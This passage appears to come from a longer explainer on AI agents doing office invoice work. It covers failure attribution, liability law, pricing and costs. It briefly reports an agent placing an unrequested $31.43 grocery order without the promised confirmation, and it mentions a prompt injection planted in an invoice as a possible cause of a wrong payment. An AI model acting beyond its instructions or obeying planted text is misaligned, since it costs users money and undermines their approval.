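The agent's own diagnosis rescued only two more runs than no diagnosis. The conditions also differed in other ways, including the format of the diagnosis and, for Gemini's diagnosis, how the researchers chose the restart point. The experiment measured whether an explanation was useful, not whether it was true. Still, it gives little reason to rely on an agent's account of its own failure. The worker can treat the account as a suggestion to check. If the agent says it made its choice because of the address,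 the screenshots should show that the address was visible to it.

### Changing one thing and running it again

A counterfactual test is stronger evidence than any explanation. The worker restores the practice copy of the accounting program to its state before the run, changes only one factor, such as the instruction, and runs the agent again. If changing the instruction makes the error rarer, the instruction contributed to it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should support claims about why agents fail with such tests, because someone reading a finished record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure.

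Restoring the starting state accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program instead of a model. Five restored copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. None of the differences changed the final result, but they showed that copies can agree with one another without matching the original run. A worker should therefore also rerun the original set-up unchanged and check that it still produces the error.

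One rerun proves little, because agents' results vary. Suppose the agent picks the wrong Hartmann in 60% of runs, whatever the instruction says. The worker adds a sentence about tax numbers, runs the agent once, and sees the right supplier. The agent would have picked the right supplier in 40% of runs without the new sentence.

Suppose instead that the worker runs each version ten times, and the agent gets invoice 17 wrong in 6 runs with the original instruction and in 1 with the corrected one (invented figures). There are 7 failures in 20 runs. If the instruction made no difference, those failures would be equally likely to fall on any of the 20 runs. The chance that at least 6 of the 7 would fall in the original group is:

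[C(10, 6) × C(10, 1) + C(10, 7) × C(10, 0)] / C(20, 7) = 2,220 / 77,520 ≈ 2.9%

This calculation is Fisher's exact test. The 2.9% applies if, before starting, the worker expected the correction to help. If a change in either direction would have counted as a finding, the figure doubles to 5.7%, just above the usual 5% limit. The result is good but not conclusive evidence that the wording matters. With 12 failures in 20 runs against 2 in 20, the one-sided figure would be about 0.1%.

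If 60% and 10% were the true failure rates, the corrected wording would prevent at least five in six of the failures that occur with the original. That would not prove that the original wording caused the payment in November, since some failures happen with either version. Ten runs are also too few to show that the corrected instruction is good enough, because one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of about 40%.

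The method works best for errors that recur often. If the agent confuses the two Hartmanns in only 2% of runs, there is an 82% chance that ten reruns of the original instruction will show no error, leaving nothing to compare. Running the agent on invoice 17 alone costs less per attempt, but the error may disappear if it depended on something earlier in the folder. If the provider has withdrawn the model version used in November, the worker has to test both instructions on the new version, which may not make the same mistake.

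### Automated attribution

Researchers have tried using a model to read the record and identify the faulty step, which would take much less computation than hundreds of reruns. Zhang, Yin and colleagues provided a baseline in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than chance.

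Newer models do better on the same data. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply asked several models which step was at fault. Errors in longer records remain difficult to trace. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, contains 1,140 failures in which the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end.

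| Test | Best result reported | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 39.3% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a method that first selects candidate steps | 24.1% |
| *CUADebug*, 144 runs by Claude in desktop programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, inspecting screenshots before and after each step | 29.2% |

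The *CUADebug* runs are the most similar to the invoice job. Two human annotators, working separately, agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of the 204 failures, so people found the task much easier than the models did. Gemini came within two steps of the human label in 47.9% of cases, and an approximate answer can still save time.

Some higher scores are misleading. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its makers created by inserting an error into a successful run, so they know where each error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that in one part of this collection, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on that part named the faulty step in at least 99.7% of cases. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 58.8% and lost about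 four points.

The labels may not identify causes. Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs, for which they had already measured the chance of success by restarting. Of the 188 answers, 7 named the step where that chance dropped most. The chance hadn't dropped at all at about two thirds of the distinct steps the models named. A human annotator did little better on a smaller set, with no drop at 5 of 10 steps. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Those reports may be correct, because agents can recover from real mistakes, but they don't identify what makes a run fail.

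*VERSE* reports that models are better at identifying the type of fault than its location. However, different models can classify the same failure differently. For *SynthDCB* (2026), a test of agents that control devices, GPT-6 Luna sorted 27,252 failures by cause and attributed 399 to the task or its evaluation. GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 399 and confirmed 212.

A model could read the record of the wrong payment and suggest two or three causes for the worker to test with reruns. If the reruns don't identify the cause, the office can still add the comparison of supplier totals, since that check doesn't depend on knowing why the agent chose the wrong Hartmann.

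## Who answers for the loss

If the reruns show that the agent skipped the tax number comparison it was instructed to make, that explains the payment to Hartmann Logistik. But a model has no money and can't be sued, so if the €1,890 isn't recovered, a person or company has to bear the loss, and it may not be the one that caused the error. For example, an employer is usually liable to outsiders for a bookkeeper's mistake.

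### Grounds for charging someone

There are four common reasons for making someone pay: they controlled the activity, they benefited from it, they could have prevented the loss, or they can insure against it.

| Candidate | Control | Benefit | Ability to prevent | Ability to insure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the worker) | Writes the instruction and releases the payments | Less dull work | Can compare entries with invoices | Poor |
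| Employer | Chooses the agent, its permissions and the time for review | Saves paid hours | Can require a second check | Good, if its policy covers agents' errors |
| Agent's provider | Trains the model and builds the harness | Fees | Can correct a fault for all customers at once | Good, since it can spread losses through its prices |
| Application's owner | Designs the forms and permissions | Fees | Can warn about similar names or delay payments | Good, for the same reason |
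| Third party who relied on the action | None over the agent | Gets the payment or the order | Can query something odd | Varies |

These grounds conflict. The provider can insure more easily than the worker, but it doesn't know which Hartmann sent invoice 17. There is a fair case for charging the employer first, because it gets most of the benefit and decides how much time the worker has for checking.

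US courts often judge carelessness by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent (B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size). This is close to the earlier rule for approvals. Under the invented figures used there, an office that skips the batch review is careless. A provider that leaves a known fault in its harness may be careless too, but the formula doesn't determine how two careless parties should divide the loss.

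### United States: contracts made by software

The main US statute on contracts made by software, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), is older than language models. It is a model law, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did, and so can one program and one individual. Other law determines the contract's terms, according to the text in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*. Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* shows that the section was still in the state's statutes in March 2026.

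In their comments, the drafters reasoned that the user is responsible because a program is a tool. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, since "the tool has no independent volition of its own". The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition. A firm could therefore cite the comments to argue that its agent was too independent to be a mere tool, but the drafters didn't name anyone else who would have to pay.

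Section 10 gives an individual a limited right to undo an error. If a person makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program, and the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it, the person can escape the contract by reporting the mistake promptly and returning what they received without having benefited from it. The standard example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site without a confirmation page.

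This right helps little when the shopper's own agent makes the mistake. Geoffrey Fowler had typed nothing wrong when Operator placed the unrequested $31.43 grocery order described earlier. The comments on section 10 treat an error by the program as a system error. The ordinary law of mistake then applies, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. That law usually protects the mistaken party only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier probably has reason to know when a five-person office orders 4,000 toner cartridges, but has none when the office orders 12 instead of 10.

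The Act also applies only to dealings between two or more people or organizations, so entering a bill in the firm's own ledger falls outside it. It leaves bank transfers to other statutes.

Agency law, the law of people who act for others, fills few of the gaps. If a human purchasing assistant exceeds their authority, the firm can sometimes refuse the contract, unless the supplier reasonably believed the assistant had authority. If the firm does refuse, the supplier may have a claim against the assistant. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. A firm whose software agent oversteps its instructions therefore has a weaker argument for refusing the contract and no assistant to share the blame.

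### Canada: a chatbot's false statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is often cited as the first ruling on who pays for an AI system's error. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the refund, arguing that it was not liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

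The tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation that the law firm Lerners lists: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue, it made the statement negligently, he relied on the statement, and he lost money as a result. The damages were $650.88, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

The case concerned what an airline's chatbot told a customer, who suffered the loss. It did not involve an agent operating an application. It would be a closer precedent if the office's agent emailed Hartmann GmbH that its money was on the way and Hartmann lost money by relying on that. Even then, it would carry little weight elsewhere. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

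### European Union: a new directive with large gaps

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software provided over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A maker is also liable for defects it introduces through later updates, and it can't exclude its liability by contract.

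However, the directive covers only these losses, and only for natural persons:

- death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

A private user whose agent deletes the family photographs could therefore have a claim under the directive for the cost of restoring them, but a company whose agent deletes its customer database would not. A company also couldn't claim for the wrong payment, because the directive doesn't compensate companies or cover purely financial losses. A private person who lost money the same way couldn't use the directive either.

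In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims for damage caused by AI systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. National contract and tort law therefore decides most disputes about an office agent's mistakes.

### Agents in a service whose owner objects

A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent use an application if the application's owner objects. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon. She found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).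 The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. No federal appeals court had previously ruled on agents under this law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Comet runs on the customer's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. On these facts, the judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with the assistant's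 help. A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which matches the drafters' reasoning in 1999. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. But they limited the ruling to this law and these facts, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law. The result might be different for an agent that runs on the provider's computers and opens the website from there.

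The ruling also leaves users exposed because, as the judges noted in a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. He sees a difficult trade-off. If websites can forbid agents by contract, people may break rules they have never read, but Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and the law has reasons to respect them.

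Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions, as MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. This argument rests on who can prevent errors, and it has some force because a shop can add a confirmation step that no agent can skip. It also serves Amazon's commercial interests, since the company sells advertising shown to people who browse its pages themselves. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

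The dispute has continued since that latest ruling. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. This could matter because the ruling depends on what those servers do. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

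For the invoice job, a user's permission is therefore probably enough to keep a locally run agent from counting as a hacker in the western United States. The accounting program's maker can still close the firm's account for breaking its terms, so the office should read those terms before the first run.

### What the providers accept

Providers limit their liability by contract. The table shows the caps in three companies' standard 2025 US terms, alongside the confirmations their current products offer. Large customers can negotiate other terms, and consumer law in many countries overrides such caps.

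| Provider | Most it pays a consumer | Most it pays a business | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees | ChatGPT Work lets the user approve important actions |
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees | Claude apps use manual approval or screening by a second model |
| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 for a free service | Twelve months' fees for the subscription | GitHub's Copilot asks before it takes control of an application |

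An office with a single subscription at €25 a month (an invented price) could recover at most €300 from any of the three, or about 16% of the wrong payment. It might not recover even that, because it would have to show that the provider broke the contract, and the terms don't promise correct results. Anthropic's consumer terms also make the user responsible for Claude's actions.

The confirmations also matter legally. A provider that asks before each payment can later point to the user's click as evidence of approval. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted that a safeguard it advertised had failed when Operator didn't ask Fowler for confirmation. A user in that position has a better argument than one who approved the order, although the cap may still apply.

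### The person who clicked "approve"

The worker may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

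One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators took a light on the control panel to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They acted on what they saw, and much of the blame fell on them. A worker who relies on the agent's report to release a batch is in a similar position.

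This objection is strong when an approval click is the only safeguard. People approve even most of the dangerous commands, so an employer or provider that relies on the click alone can expect it to fail. If the law then puts the loss on whoever clicked, the employer and provider have little reason to build a better safeguard.

But if nobody has a duty to check, unnoticed errors will continue until a supplier complains. The office has the invoices, the register and knowledge of its suppliers, all of which a provider would need to check the entries. Shneiderman warned in 1997 that talk of autonomous agents makes it too easy for people to avoid responsibility, and his warning applies to employers as much as to users. Few people can predict what the model will do, so a rule that excused everyone who couldn't would leave almost nobody responsible.

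Workers should be responsible only for checks they had the means to make. A worker who had 20 minutes, the invoices and a list of checks can fairly answer for skipping the checks. If the screen showed only the total, whoever designed that step or left no time for a better one is at fault. The stored copy of the approval screen shows which case it was.

### The wrong Hartmann

Suppose the firm and both Hartmanns are in Germany. The firm still owes Hartmann GmbH €1,890, because paying someone else doesn't settle the debt, whether a person or an agent chose the payee. Hartmann Logistik has to return the money it received by mistake, but if it is insolvent, the firm may get back little or nothing.

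The bank will probably owe nothing. Under EU payment law, a bank that pays the account number it was given has carried out the order correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to help recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer to check the payee's name against the account number, but here both belong to Hartmann Logistik, so there is no mismatch to report.

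The worker will probably not have to pay either. German labour courts do not hold employees liable for slight negligence, and they divide the loss between employee and employer for ordinary negligence. Releasing a batch from a screen that showed only the total, as the firm's procedure allowed, looks like slight negligence. Noticing the wrong name and releasing the payment anyway would be much more serious.

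The cause of the error mainly affects what the firm can recover from others. If the harness gave the model an outdated screenshot, the firm has a better claim against the provider than if the model skipped a step. If an update to the accounting program swapped two suppliers during the run, the claim is against the program's maker, subject to the maker's terms. If the invoice contained a planted prompt injection, the firm can pursue the sender, provided it can find them.

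In the most likely case, the model skipped a step and Hartmann Logistik returns the money, so the firm loses only the €300 in time and fees assumed earlier. If Hartmann returns nothing, the firm loses €2,190, and it would still bear at least €1,890 of that loss even after a successful claim against the provider. The firm should therefore ask its insurer before the first live run whether the policy covers a payment that an agent prepared and an employee released.

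## What a correct result costs

The firm would probably bear most of the loss from a wrong payment, so the cost of using an agent includes expected losses as well as the provider's fee and the worker's time. In the invoice example, the fee is about a tenth of the total cost, and undetected errors account for half.

### The full cost of one batch

The office pays a fee, a, for the run. The worker spends t_i hours writing the instruction and t_r hours reviewing the result, and each hour costs w. The agent makes m errors on average, and the reviewer finds a share d of them. That leaves d·m errors to repair at a cost of r each, and (1 − d)·m missed errors that each cause an average loss of L. The expected cost is therefore:

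cost = a + w(t_i + t_r) + d·m·r + (1 − d)·m·L

The figures below are invented, and are in dollars because AI companies charge in dollars. The share of errors found, 0.4, is close to the 39% of hidden defects that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A repair takes five minutes. The loss of $50 is an average, since a wrong due date may cost nothing and a payment to the wrong company may cost hundreds of dollars.

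| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's fee | a | $5.00 |
| Instruction | 6 minutes at $40 an hour | $4.00 |
| Review | 20 minutes at $40 an hour | $13.33 |
| Repairs | 0.4 × 0.8 × $3.33 | $1.07 |
| Missed errors | 0.6 × 0.8 × $50 | $24.00 |
| Total | | $47.40 |

Entering the invoices by hand takes two hours and costs $80. If the worker leaves an average of 0.2 errors in the ledger, the expected loss adds $10, for a total of $90. The agent saves about $43 per batch.

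The saving shrinks as errors become more expensive, because the agent's batch contains an average of 0.48 missed errors, compared with 0.2 in the worker's. The two methods cost the same when each missed error costs about $202, the solution for L in 23.40 + 0.48L = 80 + 0.2L. At $300 per missed error, delegation would cost about $167 and manual entry $140.

By the same formula, the review pays for itself when L is above $45, because it costs $13.33 of the worker's time and turns 0.32 missed errors into repairs.

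| Average loss per missed error | Cheapest method |
|---|---|
| Under $45 | Delegate without a review |
| $45 to $202 | Delegate and review |
| Over $202 | Enter the invoices by hand |

At an average loss of $50 per error, the review is barely worthwhile. But the formula assigns every error the same loss, and a reviewer can concentrate on the expensive ones. Suppose that of the 0.8 errors, 0.1 are wrong payees costing $330 each and 0.7 are minor errors costing $10 each, so the average loss is still $50. If the reviewer finds 40% of the errors, all of them minor, the expected loss from missed errors is about $37. If the 40% includes every wrong payee, it is less than $5. Checking the bank account on each payment is therefore worth more than finding a larger number of wrong reference codes.

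The formula also leaves out the cost of setup. If writing and testing the full instruction takes eight hours and costs $320, the office recovers that money after eight batches. At one batch a month, that takes eight months, and each model update in that time requires more testing.

### What goes into the agent's fee

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Screenshots count as tokens too. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the price list for November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model of that name at the same prices as Astra.

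Input makes up most of an agent's bill, because the harness sends the model much of the run's history again at every step. Providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored, which is called cached input. Suppose the invoice job takes 300 steps. At each step the model receives 50,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are new, and writes 200. At Astra's prices:

- Cached input: 14.25 million tokens at $0.40 per million = $5.70
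- New input, stored for 30 minutes: 0.75 million at $10 = $7.50
- Output: 0.06 million at $40 = $2.40

The run costs $15.60 with Astra and $3.90 with Sol. Without caching, it would cost about $122 with Astra, which is more than entering the invoices by hand. A harness that handles the history badly can therefore affect the cost more than the choice of model does.

Two models with the same token prices can also have very different costs per task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices for new input and output, but Newsroom America reports that, by OpenAI's own comparison, Astra cost 5% as much as Fable on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work mentioned earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also describes Fable as unusually expensive for its price class. At its highest effort setting, Fable cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on a general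 test of intelligence.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense", according to CloudZero, and argued that buyers should look at the price per completed task. OpenAI stood to benefit from this argument, having just launched a model at 2.5 times the promotional price of its predecessor. The argument is still reasonable, though buyers should also check what counts as a completed task.

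### Cost per attempt and cost per correct result

A benchmark's cost per task is usually the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Dividing that by the success rate gives the cost per correctly completed task. The table does this for the two-hour office tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, counting a task as correct only if the agent met every checkpoint. Most of the figures are from June 2026. Sai's figures come from its maker, as listed by Steel.dev. The last column adds the cost of a 20-minute review of every attempt, at $40 an hour, and assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.

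| Agent | Cost per attempt | Fully completed | Cost per completed task | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $416 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $299 |
| Sai | $15.70 | 28.3% | $56 | $103 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $342 |

MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, is the cheapest before review costs are included and the second most expensive afterward, because it fails about 21 times for every success and someone has to review each failure. A person takes a median of 1.6 hours per task, which costs $64 at $40 an hour. The agents' figures understate their full cost because they leave out cleaning up after failed attempts. Paying for more attempts also doesn't guarantee a correct result, since agents fail on some tasks every time.

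Agents have improved since June. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44.3% of the tasks, though another run of the same model reached only 31.4%. On OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the test, Anthropic reports a partial score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on the tasks that work offline. At a 44% success rate, each completed task costs as much as 2.3 attempts, down from 4.9 for Opus 4.8 in June.

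Working through APIs is much cheaper. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on business tasks that span several applications, such as a customer database, a mailbox and a calendar. The agent must find the right API requests, follow a policy document and enter correct data in each system. A nearly correct result counts as a failure. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the top entry completes 56.3% of tasks at $1.69 per attempt, or $3.00 per completed task. The second completes 54.3% at $0.88 per attempt, or $1.62 per completed task.

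Over 100 tasks, the top entry costs $81 more than the second entry and completes two more tasks, so each additional success costs about $41. The extra expense is worthwhile only if finishing a failed task another way costs more than $41, including the cost of the time it takes to notice the failure.

The average for all business tasks probably overstates how well agents handle invoices. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared models on AutomationBench in July and found that the share of objectives agents met in finance tasks was about half the share they met in support and operations tasks.

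### How long a run takes

In simulations that OpenAI ran for the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model took about 40 minutes per offline OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher partial score. Like costs per attempt, these times don't account for failed attempts. If an agent fully completed one task in three, 40 minutes per attempt would mean two hours of running time per completed task.

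The agent's running time costs the office little if the worker does something else meanwhile, but 40 minutes spent watching the agent costs $26.67 in worker time, more than five times the agent's fee in the example.

Agents spend most of their time on the model's calculations. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 short desktop tasks. Planning the next step and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application, while screenshots and actions took only a few percent. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a growing history. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which would take a typical user less than 30 seconds.

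Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out by hand how many steps each task needed, and found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many. Those agents and models are from early 2025 and today's are much faster, but the main ways to save time are still taking fewer steps and calling the model less often. In the June tests on *OSWORLD 2.0*, letting Claude Opus 4.8 combine several actions in one step cut the average number of steps from 190.5 to 103, slightly raised the success rate, and lowered the cost.

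### Why cheaper tokens don't make the whole job cheap

If the agent's fee in the invoice example fell from $5 to zero, the full cost would fall only from $47.40 to $42.40. The worker would still have to write the instruction and review the result, and missed errors would cost as much as before. Halving the number of errors would save $12.53, two and a half times as much as making the agent free.

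Cheaper tokens can help indirectly if the office spends the savings on finding errors. Suppose an additional $2 per batch pays for a second model to read every invoice separately, which raises the share of errors found from 40% to 70%. Each additional error found saves $46.67, the difference between a $50 loss and a $3.33 repair, so finding 0.24 more errors per batch saves about $11, or about $9 after paying for the check. The calculation ignores false alarms, which would take some of the worker's time.

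### How software sellers charge when agents do the work

The office may also have to pay the accounting program's maker for the agent's use of it. Makers of business software usually charge per user, which made sense when each user was a person who could do only so much in a day. One agent can do the work of several people through a single account, so the maker may lose income even as customers use its program more. Some software makers are preparing for this. Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* reported in May that Salesforce was making its main business software directly available to agents. It also quoted Aaron Levie, the head of the storage company Box, who expects agents to use APIs instead of the screen.

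If the software is priced per user, the separate account recommended earlier for the agent adds to the cost. If an additional licence costs $40 a month (an invented price) and the office processes one batch a month, the full cost rises from $47.40 to $87.40, almost as much as manual entry. With four batches a month, the licence adds $10 to each. A failed run adds no licence fee, but the office still pays for the tokens and the worker's time.

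With per-action pricing, the customer pays for each operation, such as looking up a supplier or creating a bill. In 2025, Salesforce introduced a price of $0.10 per action for its agents. At that price, three actions per invoice would add $12 to the cost of the batch. If an agent fails and starts again, the customer pays for both runs, so the seller has little reason to make the agent more efficient.

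Pricing by the token works the same way, and three price changes in 2026 left this risk with the customer:

- On 9 November, Anthropic cut its price for its strongest generally available model by 20%, from $10 and $50 per million tokens of input and output to $8 and $40, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports.
- On 17 November, OpenAI made the same cut with GPT-6.2 Astra, and reduced the price of cached input by 60%.
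- OpenAI also introduced token prices for ChatGPT in place of an earlier way of charging. GPT-6 Pro costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output.

Under all three, a failed run costs as much as a successful one that uses the same number of tokens. Subscriptions reduce the cost of failed runs a little. ChatGPT plans include some agent use, so a failed run costs nothing extra until the customer reaches the limit and has to buy credits.

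The second change also shows that a more efficient model can reduce costs by more than the cut in token prices alone. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. No token price fell by more than 60%, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens.

When a seller charges per outcome, the customer pays only for successful attempts, so the seller has to recover the cost of failed attempts from the successful ones. For example, a seller using the second entry on Zapier's leaderboard, which costs $0.88 per attempt, would have to charge at least $1.62 per completed task to cover its costs.

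The contract also has to define a result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced a price of $0.99 per resolved question in 2023. It counts a question as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, though some of those customers may have given up. For invoices, saved bills are easy to count, but the count includes bills for the wrong Hartmann. The office wants correct bills, and someone has to check each bill to know whether it is correct.

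Even when an outcome price is well defined, the buyer usually gets back only the fee for a wrong result. If the office pays $0.50 per correct bill and later discovers a wrong one, it gets back $0.50, but the error costs an average of $50. To shift that loss too, the office would need a seller that agrees to compensate it for errors, and that seller would have to include the expected losses in its price.

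## What the skill of operating software is worth

An office can delegate its invoices to an agent instead of paying someone to enter them by hand, so the cost of delegation limits what it will pay that person. In the invoice example, the limit is about $37 for two hours of work that used to earn $80. But the $80 paid for three abilities, and an agent mainly replaces one.

Operating skill is knowing how to get a particular result from an application, such as how to find the payment run in an accounting program or reverse a saved bill. Specifying is deciding which result the office wants and stating it completely, including exceptions such as leaving out disputed invoices. Checking is finding out whether the result is right, for example by noticing that a credit note was entered as a bill. Someone who enters invoices by hand does all three within the same few minutes, so offices have had little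 reason to price them separately.

### The most an office will pay an operator

If the office delegates, it pays the full cost worked out in the previous section, including the expected loss from missed errors. If it hires an operator, it pays the operator and also bears the loss from the operator's own mistakes. The most it will pay is therefore:

price cap = full cost of delegation − expected loss from the operator's own errors

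With the earlier invented figures, delegation costs $23.40 + 0.48L, where L is the average loss per missed error, and the operator's mistakes cost 0.2L. The cap is the difference, $23.40 + 0.28L. When L is $50, the cap is $37.40, or $18.70 an hour. When L is $202, the cap is back at about $80.

The cap also depends on how well the reviewer finds the agent's errors and on how many the agent makes:

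| Situation | Cap at $50 per missed error | Cap at $202 per missed error |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer finds 20% of the agent's errors | $39 | $112 |
| The reviewer finds 40% | $37 | $80 |
| The reviewer finds 80% | $22 | $16 |
| The reviewer finds 40%, and the agent makes half as many errors | $19 | $31 |

(For the $39 and the $19, the office skips the review, because it would cost more than it saves.)

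Operating skill keeps its price where the agent's errors are expensive and hard to find, but only as long as delegation leaves more errors in the ledger than the operator would. If a reviewer finds 80% of the agent's errors, 0.16 errors per batch remain, compared with 0.2 when the operator does the work, so a higher loss per error then favors delegation.

The same figures also show how much a better reviewer is worth. In the earlier example, finding 70% of the errors instead of 40% saved the office $11 per batch. If a better reviewer achieves this in the same 20 minutes, the office could pay them up to $34 an hour above the normal wage, or up to $143 above it when L is $202. It would pay that much only if such reviewers were scarce. If many people could review that well, competition would push their pay back towards $40.

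### When demand for a tool collapses

Wages need not fall to the price cap. A worker who can earn $30 an hour elsewhere will turn down $18.70, so the office will delegate the invoices to an agent, and wage statistics won't show a pay cut.

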